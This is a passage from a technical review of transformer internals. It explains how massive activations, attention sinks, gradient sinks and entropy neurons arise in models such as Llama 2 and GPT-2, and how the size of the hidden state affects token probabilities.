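The spike direction must then be close to an eigenvector of *R* with an eigenvalue near −1. An eigenvalue of −0.9 would leave a tenth of the spike, and one of −1.1 would leave a tenth with the opposite sign. In layer 31 of Llama 2 7B, researchers found an eigenvector close to the high-norm direction with a relatively large negative eigenvalue, as expected from this argument.

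Unlike the matrix, the real layer normalizes its input, which removes almost all effect of the spike's length. It can therefore cancel the spike only because the plateau has nearly the same height every time. If someone doubles the spike in the middle of the model, layer 31 should still subtract roughly the usual amount and leave about half of the enlarged spike.

### First tokens and full stops

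In Llama 2 7B, the first token and the first full stop reach their very large norms in different ways. Wang and colleagues separated the two by removing all attention blocks and feeding every vocabulary entry to the model on its own. Without attention, the norms of most tokens no longer rose in layer 2. The five tokens with the largest norms included the full stop, the Chinese full stop, the line break and the special marker that opens a text. For these tokens, the embedding and the feed-forward blocks are enough to produce a large norm.

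With attention in place, almost every vocabulary entry rises when it comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found this for 31,887 of the 32,000 entries in Llama 2 7B (99.65 percent), and for at least 98 percent in each of the six other models they tested. They attribute this to the first token attending only to itself, which makes its attention weight always 1. The attention block then multiplies the token's normalized vector by the same matrix for every prompt, which moves the vector toward the trigger direction.

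Even embeddings that the model never learned behave this way. Wang and colleagues put 32,000 random vectors in the first position. After layer 2, these vectors had higher norms than ordinary tokens later in a text, which average 46.88, though their norms could be lower than those of learned tokens. A large norm at the first position is therefore not evidence that the model recognized the token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the few exceptions to their rule are mostly rare characters whose embeddings have stayed close to their initial values. The two findings are compatible if the norms of such vectors do grow, but not always enough to count as spikes.

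The fixed attention matrix alone probably does not explain why random vectors reach the trigger. Reversing the sign of a vector reverses the output of a linear map, so a map that moves one vector toward the trigger moves its opposite away. If the trigger responds to only one sign, half of all random embeddings would miss it. The feed-forward block of layer 1, which comes between the embedding and the spike, is nonlinear, so it could move both a vector and its opposite toward the trigger.

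Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that early attention heads at full stops and line breaks give most of their weight to the token itself, whatever comes before it, so that it is nearly as isolated as a first token. The experiment without attention shows that a full stop in Llama 2 7B can reach a very high norm without this effect. But attention must play some part, because only the first full stop in a text has a very high norm. Without attention, every full stop would go through identical computations and rise in the same way, so later full stops must receive something from earlier positions that prevents the rise.

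To find out why a token's residual norm rises in another model, one can measure the norm with the token at the first position, at a later position, and alone with the attention outputs set to zero. If the norm rises only at the first position and only with attention, the token's position causes the rise. If it still rises without attention, the token's embedding and the feed-forward weights are enough to cause it.

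### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

The linear approximation identifies the trigger direction but does not explain how an ordinary input can produce such a large output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain it by the multiplication inside SwiGLU. They observed that for spike tokens in Llama 2 7B, SiLU changes the gate values very little. If one treats it as leaving them unchanged, neuron *j* has the activation

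$$a_j \approx (g_j\cdot\tilde h)(u_j\cdot\tilde h)$$

In the neurons responsible for the spike, the gate and up rows are nearly collinear, meaning that they point along almost the same line. Both factors then measure the same component of the input, and their product is close to its square multiplied by a constant. Summing over all neurons gives coordinate *k* of the output:

$$y_k \approx \tilde h^\top S_k\,\tilde h, \qquad S_k=\tfrac12\sum_j W_{kj}\left(g_j u_j^\top+u_j g_j^\top\right)$$

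where $W_{kj}$ is an entry of the down matrix. For the coordinates that spike, one eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $S_k$ is far larger than the others, so the output depends almost entirely on the corresponding unit eigenvector *s*. RMSNorm gives $\tilde h$ a length of √*d* once one has moved its gain into the gate and up matrices. If $\theta$ is the angle between $\tilde h$ and *s*, then

$$y_k \approx \lambda\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2=\lambda\left(\sqrt d\,\cos\theta\right)^2=\lambda\,d\cos^2\theta$$

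At least one copy of the paper prints the last line as $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which does not follow from the line before it because the square applies to both factors. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also give the result with the square. The difference is large, for example when *d* = 4,096 and $\lambda$ = 0.5.

| Cosine | $\lambda\,d\cos^2\theta$ | $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.5 | 3.2 |
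| 0.2 | 81.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.4 | 327.7 | 12.8 |
| 0.8 | 1,310.7 | 25.6 |

In the correct formula, doubling the cosine quadruples the output. For an input in a random direction, the squared cosine averages 1/*d*, so the output averages $\lambda$. With *d* = 4,096, a perfectly aligned input gives 4,096 times as much, so one block can produce a spike at a few positions and almost nothing elsewhere.

This account also lets one search without any text, by computing the overall size of the matrix $\sum_j W_{kj}\,g_j u_j^\top$ for every coordinate $k$ in every feed-forward block and looking for outliers. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found outliers only in the step-up and step-down blocks. In Llama 3 8B, coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062 stood out, which are the same coordinates that spike when the model runs.

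They also found that the matrices $S_k$ for different spike coordinates in Llama 2 7B have nearly the same leading eigenvector. An input aligned with that eigenvector therefore raises all of these coordinates together, in proportions set by the matrices' eigenvalues, which explains why high-norm tokens share a direction. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did not clearly find a shared eigenvector in their 1.28-billion-parameter model, where the average absolute cosine between leading eigenvectors was 0.53 for massive coordinates and 0.46 for ordinary ones. But they averaged over all 16 layers and counted a coordinate as massive once it reached only five times the median. A direction shared by a few extreme coordinates in one block could easily disappear in that average, so their result does not refute the finding for Llama 2 7B.

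A more serious objection, from Mao and colleagues, concerns the assumption about SiLU. They compared the gate values before and after SiLU at the first position. In Llama 2 7B, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97 and a length ratio of 0.81, close enough to 1 for the assumption to roughly hold. The same measures were 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.30 and 0.12 in QwQ-32B, so the derivation above does not apply directly to those models.

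The quadratic growth holds despite the objection. Mao and colleagues proved that if one coordinate of the normalized input takes a large enough value *x* and the others stay fixed, the output of any SwiGLU block approaches *x*² times a fixed vector. SiLU only switches off the neurons whose gate values become strongly negative. The assumption fails for the whole vector of gate values in Qwen because that vector includes values from thousands of neurons unrelated to the spike.

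They also identified a coordinate in each of six models that seems to trigger the massive activations. They found it by averaging the input to the step-up block over random sequences, separately for the first and second positions, and taking the coordinate where the two averages differed most. In Llama 2 7B it is coordinate 310, counting from 0. In Llama 3.2 1B it is coordinate 894, which had a value of 8.8 at the first token in one example and values between −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four. When they gave the step-up block in Llama 3.2 1B random inputs, it produced massive activations if the largest value was at coordinate 894, but not if it was at coordinate 0 or 1742.

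That experiment shows that a large value at this coordinate is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. In another test, they overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token of ten ordinary sentences and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. Its share stayed near 89 percent for every value down to −2.5, including values that are normal for other tokens, and fell to about 46 percent only at −7.5 and below. The rest of the first token's vector evidently helps keep the token an attention sink. Tracing should therefore target a direction, whose largest component may be a single coordinate.

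### Where the linear and quadratic accounts agree

Both accounts locate the rise in Llama 2 7B in the feed-forward block of layer 2 and the fall in layer 31. In both, a token triggers the rise only if it has a large enough component along one input direction, and the block's output then points in a nearly fixed direction whatever else the token contains. Either method is enough to find the block and the two directions.

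The linear and quadratic accounts differ in how the output grows with alignment. A straight line that matches the quadratic formula at a cosine of 0.4 in the table above predicts 163.8 at 0.2, twice the correct value, and 655.4 at 0.8, half the correct value. The linear account is therefore an approximation that works best near the inputs used to fit it, and its singular value is not a reliable guide to how far a spike would shrink if the alignment were weaker. If the input is reversed, a linear map reverses its output, while the purely quadratic formula gives the same output as before. In a real SwiGLU block, SiLU should switch off most of the neurons responsible when the input is reversed, and in Llama 3.2 1B the massive activations did disappear when Mao and colleagues set coordinate 894 to −25.

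The quadratic formula also applies only to blocks that multiply two projections or square one. It doesn't cover GPT-2 or Pythia, which have no gate matrix and use GELU, an activation function that grows roughly in proportion to a large positive input. Such blocks can still produce sudden spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the feed-forward block, and the largest activation was 3,369 with GELU and 3,818 with SwiGLU. It was 688 with a single linear layer and 637 when more attention replaced the feed-forward blocks. In those last two models the growth built up over several layers, so block-by-block subtraction would show a series of moderate contributions and no single step-up block.

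## Why training produces large norms

The quadratic amplifier explains how a trained model produces a spike, but not why training creates the amplifier. Training changes the weights only to make the correct next token more probable, and normalization removes most of the information about the residual stream's length before the blocks process it, so a longer vector does not directly improve the prediction. Large norms must either help indirectly or be a side effect of something else. Gradual growth occurs over many layers, while spikes appear within one, as Shi and colleagues also found, so the two probably have different causes.

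### Gradual growth as a way to outweigh old content

Norms may grow with depth because a transformer can outweigh old content more easily than it can erase it. To erase a vector *v* from the stream, a block has to add −*v* at the right length. But the block reads a normalized copy of the stream, which contains *v*'s share of the stream but not its length, so the block has no direct way to match that length. It can outweigh *v* without matching its length, by writing new content slightly longer. If each layer of GPT-2 XL writes vectors 4.5 percent longer than the layer before, content from 16 layers back counts half as much as new content, even though no block has removed it.

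If this is right, the growth should be built into the weights, and later blocks should write longer vectors even when they receive the same input. Alternatively, the stream might collect more features with depth, and inputs with more features might produce longer outputs. Experiments on GPT-2 XL support the first explanation. When each feed-forward block receives random vectors of fixed length, its outputs grow between layers 30 and 43 at about the same rate as outputs from real inputs. In the attention blocks, the norms of the combined value and output matrices also rise at about the same rate as the blocks' outputs.

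The random vectors match real ones only in growth rate. They activate about four times as many feed-forward neurons and produce outputs with much larger norms. No feed-forward weight matrix grows at that rate on its own, and part of the growth seems to come from a rising share of active neurons. Even a perfect match would show only that training put the growth into the weights, not that this happened because the growth helps outweigh old content.

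Cancellation is also easier than the account suggests, since some EleutherAI models and Llama 3.1 70B partly cancel older content in some of their layers. A block can learn the right norm for −*v* if the residual stream's norm is predictable, as it is where late layers cancel spikes. The account is therefore more convincing for positions whose norms vary between texts.

Weight decay shrinks weights by a small fraction at each training step, which should discourage growth that serves no purpose. OPT and GPT-Neo models show gradual norm growth although their developers trained them with a decay coefficient of 0.1, which suggests that the growth is useful enough to persist despite the decay. But many training programs exempt the normalization gains from weight decay. These gains can then increase without decay shrinking them, which lengthens the vector a block reads and usually the one it writes.

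The main competing explanation is that block outputs accumulate in the residual stream, so the norm would grow somewhat even if growth served no purpose. But accumulation alone is too slow to match the growth in GPT-2 XL, so something must also increase the norms of later outputs.

Training updates weights using gradients, which give the direction and rate at which a small change in a vector or weight would raise the loss. A gradient that changes by a constant percentage per layer changes exponentially over many layers, and the weights that learn from it might also come to differ exponentially from layer to layer. One objection is that in a pre-norm transformer, every block's output reaches the final normalization directly through the residual sum, so its gradient need not pass through all the later blocks.

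Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, provide some evidence for that reply. In two models they trained, with 0.1 billion and 1 billion parameters, the length of the stream's gradient usually changed little across an attention block. But they plotted the change on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 1.045 is a shift of only 0.02, so their measurements rule out strong compounding but not the few percent per layer that would be enough here.

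A more direct test would be to change the residual update so that old content fades automatically:

$$h_{i+1} = 0.957\,h_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i))$$

Here *i* counts whole layers, and 0.957 is 1/1.045. If models trained this way still wrote longer vectors at each layer, the need to outweigh old content could not be the main reason for the growth. That explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Spikes as a place for unwanted attention

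An attention head's weights sum to one, so it must distribute its full attention even when nothing in the text is useful to it. Suppose it attends to 1,000 positions with equal scores. Each gets 0.1 percent of the attention, and the head adds the average of 1,000 irrelevant vectors, called values, to the residual stream. If one position instead scores 9.1 higher than the rest, it gets 90 percent of the attention, and the head adds almost nothing if that position's value is short. Values are unusually short at attention sinks.

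A spike makes such a position easy for an attention head to find. After normalization, the vector at a spike position consists almost entirely of a few coordinates in nearly fixed proportions. Its key, the vector used to score the position, is therefore almost the same in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these keys typically lie in only one or two dimensions, so a head can learn to score them above all others. More dimensions per head should make these keys easier to separate from the rest. In 7-billion-parameter models that they trained on 100 billion tokens, increasing the dimensions per head from 8 to 128 raised the share of heads with an attention sink from 4.1 to 46.0 percent and the largest activation from 291 to 3,818.

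The best evidence for this account comes from giving heads another way to add nothing. A gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed these numbers from the current hidden state, separately for each channel of the output, only 4.5 percent of heads had a sink and the largest activation was 202. When the numbers were learned but the same for every input, 42.2 percent of heads had a sink and the largest activation was 1,922. Being able to reduce a head's output depending on the input therefore seems to remove the need for both sinks and spikes.

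Unwanted attention does not explain the size of the spikes, however. The same researchers trained a model on texts of up to 4,096 tokens but computed the loss only from position 1,024 onward. The share of heads with a sink fell to 13.0 percent, while the largest activation rose tenfold to 38,470. Doubling the training data had the opposite effect, raising the share to 63.3 percent and lowering the largest activation to 1,848. If spikes served only to support sinks, the size of the spikes and the share of heads with a sink should not move so far in opposite directions.

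### Spikes as a brake on gradients

A large norm has little direct effect on what the next block computes, but it does affect the gradients that pass back through normalization. Chen and colleagues argue that this is why spikes form at attention sinks. Attention carries values forward to later positions and gradients backward by the same weights. If $a_{ts}$ is the attention that position *t* gives to position *s*, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output at *t*, then the gradient at the value of *s* is

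$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\,g_t$$

Suppose 1,000 positions each give half their attention to the first token. If their gradients all point the same way, the first token's value receives 500 times the gradient of a single position. If the gradients are independent and average to zero, the factor is about 16 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.5²). Chen and colleagues call a position where gradients collect a gradient sink.

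RMSNorm reduces the gradient on its way back to the stream. If $g_y$ is the gradient at its output, the gradient at its input *x* satisfies

$$\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\| \le \frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\,\|g_y\|$$

apart from the tiny constant in RMSNorm. Doubling the norm halves this upper limit, so a very long vector at the sink can keep the collected gradient from overwhelming the rest of the stream's gradient.

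Gradient sinks appear in trained models. Chen and colleagues compared the gradient at the first token with the average over the next 31 positions in Llama-3.1-8B, three other open-weight models and their own models. The median ratio across layers was typically between 10 and 100. Most of the excess came through the values, and a smaller part came through the keys. The gradients for the open-weight models were computed after training, so they may differ from those that shaped the weights.

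To test whether the gradients cause the spikes, they trained models with a modification called V-scale, which replaces each value *v* by

$$\hat v = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + C}\,v$$

where *C* is a learned positive number. Long values pass almost unchanged, but short ones, such as those at sinks, shrink. If $\|v\|^2$ is a ninth of *C*, the value shrinks to a tenth. The gradient that passes back shrinks to between 10 and 28 percent, depending on its direction. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale lowered the median gradient ratio from about 40.3 to 5.6. The attention sinks remained, but the first token's norm was much smaller.

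V-scale also changes the values, which could have caused the difference. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a control model that used the original values in the forward pass and applied the V-scale formula only to the gradients. This model also kept substantial attention sinks and had much smaller spikes. This is the strongest evidence for any account of spikes, because only the training signal changed. However, the evidence covers only one model size, and all the models in the study are Llama-type.

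The account still has two gaps. Gradient descent lowers the loss but does not directly favor small gradients, so it is unclear how training produces a large norm. And as McClendon and colleagues point out, the inequality gives the minimum norm needed to reduce a gradient to a given size, but no maximum. It therefore cannot explain why spikes stop growing and later decline.

### Why spikes occupy single coordinates

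Unwanted attention and gradient sinks do not explain why the extra length is concentrated in a few coordinates. The same length spread evenly over thousands of coordinates would make none of them massive. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's function essentially unchanged, so something in the model or its training must favour the coordinate axes.

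Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of extreme coordinates in the residual stream of a 200-million-parameter model. One candidate was LayerNorm, which applies a separate gain to each coordinate and subtracts their mean. When they replaced it with a version that does neither, the extreme coordinates remained and were, if anything, slightly more extreme. Another candidate was limited numerical precision, which might make it useful to keep large numbers in their own coordinates. But rotating the stream of a trained model barely changed its loss, and models trained with random rotations between the stream and the blocks performed as well as the original. The outliers disappeared from the rotated stream, which suggests that the model's performance does not depend on having them there.

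That left the Adam optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. On the first step, for example, gradients of 1 and 0.01 produce changes of about equal size. The calculation treats each weight separately, so its result depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. The three researchers blamed Adam only provisionally and said another mechanism might be involved.

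Later evidence supports the link between Adam and large coordinates. McClendon and colleagues cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model that did not develop the usual outliers. Park and colleagues had trained it on a trillion tokens with an optimizer chosen to avoid favouring any axes. McClendon's team also measured how strongly the gradients in Pythia-410m pushed the weights behind each large coordinate to grow. The raw push was about 0.0001, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01, so weight decay would outweigh it without Adam's rescaling. After rescaling, the push exceeded the coefficient for the large coordinates and stayed near zero for random ones.

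The coordinates that become massive vary with the random seed, so Adam does not determine them. In three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in the seed, the three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in the first, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. They are settled early; in the first run, the final three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. A list of massive coordinates from one model therefore does not carry over to another training run, even with the same architecture and data. McClendon and colleagues could not explain why some large coordinates stay large and others collapse.

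The gradients depend little on how many coordinates make up the norm. When McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time from the sink position of their 51-million-parameter model, the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the RMS of the whole vector, and the largest coordinate had no special effect. Gradient sinks may therefore explain why a position has a large norm, while Adam explains why that norm is concentrated in a few coordinates.

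### How weight decay limits spikes

Weight decay pulls harder on large weights, so it can stop a spike from growing. McClendon and colleagues describe the peak as a balance. If the size of the massive activation is *m*, and the weights that write it are proportional to *m*, then decay pulls them down at a rate proportional to $\lambda m$, where $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. If the push from Adam falls as 1/*m*, the two are equal when

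$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m_{\text{peak}} = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda}} \propto \lambda^{-1/2}$$

with *c* a constant. Quadrupling the coefficient should halve the peak. When they trained models with different coefficients, the measured exponent lay between −0.51 and −0.57, and stronger decay also brought the peak earlier. With no decay, the activation had not peaked by the end of the run.

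The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 1/*m* form was chosen to fit these peaks. The growth before the peak is a better check. If the push is proportional to 1/*m*, the weights should grow with the square root of time, and they did. But the $\lambda^{-1/2}$ scaling may not be specific to spikes. If an optimizer takes steps of constant length *s* at right angles to a weight vector *w*, each step adds *s*² to the vector's squared length. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ at learning rate $\eta$ removes about $2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2$ per step. The two balance when the length is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, whatever function the weights serve.

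The evidence that weight decay causes the later decline comes from an experiment in which McClendon and colleagues continued training from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without weight decay. The median size of the coordinates kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11 percent at a constant learning rate and by 18 percent when the learning rate fell on the usual schedule. The massive activation itself, however, only levelled off at a constant learning rate.

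At a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, the massive activation fell by about a fifth while the norm of the weights that write it rose from 10.8 to 11.5, so shrinking weights do not explain the decline either. The study leaves the cause open. The balance equation therefore accounts for the activation's rise and peak but not its decline.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw a similar effect in a much larger model. Turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, but the model's predictions did not improve. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 10.1 to 10.4. An unusually large activation may reflect only the training settings.

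### Models that do without spikes

Several designs predict text about as well without large spikes, so spikes are not necessary for a good language model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed only the normalization of their 7-billion-parameter model and obtained these results:

| Normalization | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
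| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with queries and keys normalized | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich normalization applies an RMSNorm to each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. This fixes the output's norm, apart from the gain, so one block cannot easily write a value in the thousands. The variant in the third row normalizes queries and keys instead of the block's input. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that squeezes each coordinate separately into a fixed range, so a huge coordinate no longer shrinks the others.

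All three designs keep their attention sinks, so a sink does not require a spike. The DynamicTanh result is also compatible with the gradient account. The tanh function passes back only about 1 percent of the gradient at an input of 3, so a coordinate can block gradients without reaching the thousands. The differences in perplexity are too small to show that any of these designs is better than pre-norm. The table provides no evidence about gradual growth, because it lists only the largest activation and not the norms at ordinary positions.

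An existing model can also lose its spikes through further training. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models in steps, each time replacing division by each vector's own standard deviation with division by a fixed average, then training the model briefly. The first token's norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3 of the original GPT-2 Medium, but stays at roughly 300 to 500 throughout the version without LayerNorm. This makes sense if normalization is what makes spikes harmless, because without it a vector several times longer than usual would enter the next block at full length.

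The share of heads with a sink fell much less, from 55.3 to 45.3 percent. Baroni and colleagues had added a penalty on differences in norm between positions, which could by itself have shortened the first token's vector, but they saw the same change in experiments without the penalty. Removing LayerNorm reduced accuracy only slightly on most text. On held-out web text, GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm had a loss 0.025 higher than a copy that kept LayerNorm and had the same amount of extra training. GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm did about as well on most text, but extreme errors on a very small number of sequences in one collection raised its average loss there to 130, compared with 2.4 for the original.

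Gated attention removes sinks as well as spikes, and its developers have tested it in much longer training runs. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied the output of each attention head by a gate computed from the current token's normalized state. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity improved from 6.18 to 6.13, and sudden jumps in the training loss became much rarer. The gates also allowed a higher learning rate. In trillion-token runs at a rate of 0.008, a 48-layer model failed to train without gates but reached a perplexity of 7.08 with them. The ungated model reached 7.36 at a lower rate.

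A model without massive activations can still have unusually large coordinates. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, gives each attention head a learned alternative to attending to a real token. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS has neither attention sinks on real tokens nor massive activations, but that the same few coordinates are large across its inputs. The paper calls these residual sinks and argues that they rescale the rest of the vector during normalization, which would let a model control how strongly the other coordinates reach the next block. If so, a model still has a reason to keep large values in its residual stream even when its design removes the spike at the first token.

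## How hidden-state size affects token probabilities

If a large coordinate rescales the rest of the vector during normalization, the effect matters most at the final normalization, because no later block can compensate for it. Extra length in the last hidden state changes the token probabilities only if it also changes the vector's direction, and which tokens become more likely depends on the components that added the length.

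### Scaling the last hidden state

Let $h$ be the last hidden state at the position where the model is predicting the next token, and let $w_v$ be the unembedding column for token *v*, with each coordinate multiplied by the gain of the final RMSNorm. The token's logit is then

$$z_v(h)=\frac{w_v\cdot h}{\sqrt{\mathrm{RMS}(h)^2+\varepsilon}}$$

Scaling *h* by a positive number scales the numerator and the RMS equally, so the logits don't change, apart from the negligible effect of $\varepsilon$. The same holds under LayerNorm, whose bias adds a fixed amount to each token's logit regardless of the text.

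Because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, it helps to write down the gap between two tokens *a* and *b*. Leaving out $\varepsilon$, the gap under RMSNorm is

$$z_a - z_b=\frac{(w_a-w_b)\cdot h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}$$

The numerator measures how strongly the state favours *a* over *b*, and the denominator contains the state's total length. Growth changes the gap only when the numerator and denominator change by different factors, which requires a change in direction. Experiments in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) support a similar conclusion. The behaviour of models with 7 to 120 billion parameters depended on the direction of the residual stream rather than its magnitude.

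The hidden state's length cancels out only if the model has a final normalization. In Baroni and colleagues' GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, doubling the last hidden state doubles the part of every gap between two tokens' logits that depends on the text. An unusually long vector could make the model extremely confident in a wrong token, which may explain their GPT-2 XL model's extreme errors on a few sequences.

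### Growth that the unembedding barely reads

The unembedding barely reads a direction if moving along it shifts all logits by nearly the same amount, often close to zero. Growth in such a direction leaves the numerators alone and raises the denominator, so every gap shrinks. Suppose the readable part of the vector has a norm of 10, and a block adds an unread part of norm 17.3 at right angles to it. The new norm is

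$$\sqrt{10^2+17.3^2}\approx 20$$

The total has doubled, and all gaps between logits are half as large. Setting the sampling temperature to 2 would have the same effect, because it divides every logit by 2.

Halving the gaps can change the output drastically because the vocabulary is so large. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens in which one token is *g* logits above 49,999 equal others. Together the others have the probability

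$$\frac{49{,}999\,e^{-g}}{1+49{,}999\,e^{-g}}$$

The table starts from a gap of 15 and adds unread parts of different sizes to the readable part of norm 10.

| Unread norm | Total norm | Gap in logits | Probability of all other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 11.2 | 13.4 | 6.9% |
| 10 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 55.3% |
| 17.3 | 20 | 7.5 | 96.5% |

In the last row, the top token has a probability of only 3.5 percent, but it is still about 1,800 times as probable as any other token. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, therefore produces the same text as before. Sampling draws one of the other 49,999 tokens in 96.5 percent of cases. Most vocabulary entries are uncommon words or fragments, so the result will usually be a rare token.

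The result is similar when the other tokens have unequal logits. If those logits follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 and the tokens start with the same total probability of 1.5 percent, halving all logit gaps raises that total to about 90 percent.

The effect depends heavily on the sampling settings. If the software samples only from the 50 most probable tokens (top-k sampling), the probability of the top token in the last row of the table rises back to 97.4 percent. Top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, helps much less when the distribution is flat. With a threshold of 90 percent, it would still keep about 44,800 tokens.

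In a model with a final RMSNorm, hidden-state growth in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores shrinks the gaps between logits without changing their order, so it cannot explain an odd token that also appears under greedy decoding. With a final LayerNorm, such growth can sometimes change the top token, because LayerNorm's bias does not shrink with the gaps. Suppose the text gives one token a 2-logit lead over another, and the bias reduces that lead to 1. If growth halves the part that depends on the text, the tokens tie, and any further growth puts the other token ahead.

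### Entropy neurons

Trained models contain neurons that lower confidence by lengthening the hidden state in directions that have little direct effect on token probabilities. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied these neurons in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). They are called entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The researchers searched the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small for neurons with large output weights but nearly the same direct effect on every logit. Weight decay would probably have shrunk those weights unless the neurons helped prediction indirectly.

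The unembedding of GPT-2 Small has 768 singular values, and roughly the last dozen are close to zero. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the directions that correspond to these small values. To measure the effect of the length these neurons add to the hidden state, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in loss. They did this once with the LayerNorm denominator recomputed and once with it fixed at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, fixing the denominator removed much of the effect on loss.

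The denominator accounted for about 80 percent of the effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma. Part of the difference may come from dropout, a training method that randomly sets some values to zero. When two versions of Pythia 160M differed only in dropout, the one trained with it had smaller lowest singular values, which lets entropy neurons change the hidden state's size with less direct effect on the logits.

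Lower confidence can improve predictions. Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents a much larger loss when the model is confident and wrong. In one text about skin treatments, the model was confident that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", but the text continued differently. The neuron was active there and reduced the loss.

The neuron has a larger effect on repeated text. When Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row, its predictions became much more confident in the second half. Capping neuron 2378 at its first-half average reduced entropy in the second half by up to 70 percent, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming even more confident. A longer last hidden state on some prompts can therefore be part of how a normally functioning model handles uncertainty.

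Later work supports this account. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) cites a finding by Baroni and colleagues that ablating the entropy neurons no longer changes the loss once LayerNorm is removed from GPT-2. If the neurons had acted mainly by changing the numerators, ablating them should still have had an effect.

Other sources can also add length to the hidden state that has little effect on the logits. Xu describes a 2024 study in which Nicola Cancedda examined the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values in LLaMA-2 models and concluded that their main role inside the network is to support attention sinks. In ten other models, Xu found that these directions held 1.5 to 6.6 times their proportional share of the residual stream's variance shortly before the last hidden state. Much of the variation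 between texts is therefore in directions that the unembedding reads weakly.

Guda found something similar with another measure. On prompts that call for a one-word answer, the part of the residual stream most closely tied to the predicted token varied in fewer than 20 effective dimensions, out of thousands. The remaining directions aligned only weakly with that token's unembedding column, but disturbing them still changed the text that the models generated. These directions may also align more strongly with other tokens' columns, so growth in them is not necessarily unread in the sense used here.

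### Writes that favour common or rare tokens

A block can also write in a direction that the unembedding reads strongly but that reflects only how common each token is. If $f_v$ is the frequency of token *v* in the training text, such a write adds $c\log f_v$ to every logit, where *c* may be positive or negative. The new probabilities are

$$p'_v=\frac{p_v\,f_v^{\,c}}{\sum_u p_u\,f_u^{\,c}}$$

Suppose one token makes up one in a hundred tokens of the training text and another makes up one in ten million. With *c* = −0.5, the rare token's probability rises by a factor of about 316 (the square root of 100,000) relative to the common token's, and with *c* = 0.5 it falls by the same factor. Either change shifts the gap between their logits by only 5.8, so the write may be too small to stand out in a norm curve.

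Stolfo and colleagues looked for token-frequency neurons, which move the output toward or away from the overall token frequencies. They used Pythia 410M because its training text was public, so they could count the tokens. They replaced each last-layer neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss. Then they repeated the measurement after restoring the logits' original component along the direction of log frequency. If restoring it removed much of the effect, they classed the neuron as a token-frequency neuron. They also found such neurons in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small, although in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons did more to move the output in this way.

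One of these neurons, number 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. The more active it is, the closer the model's prediction comes to the overall token frequencies, because Pythia on average predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies. Promoting rare tokens is therefore part of this model's ordinary operation. If the neuron became far more active than usual, it could presumably make rare tokens too probable, but no such case appeared in the experiments.

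Coordinates with extreme values in the last layer seem to have the opposite effect. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) examined them in many models and found that they boost frequent tokens. Ablating very few of them significantly changed the models' performance. Their extreme values seem to come from the main directions of the last feed-forward block's down matrix and from large weights and biases in the final normalization. They appear early in training, after an initial phase in which the model predicts frequent words by other means.

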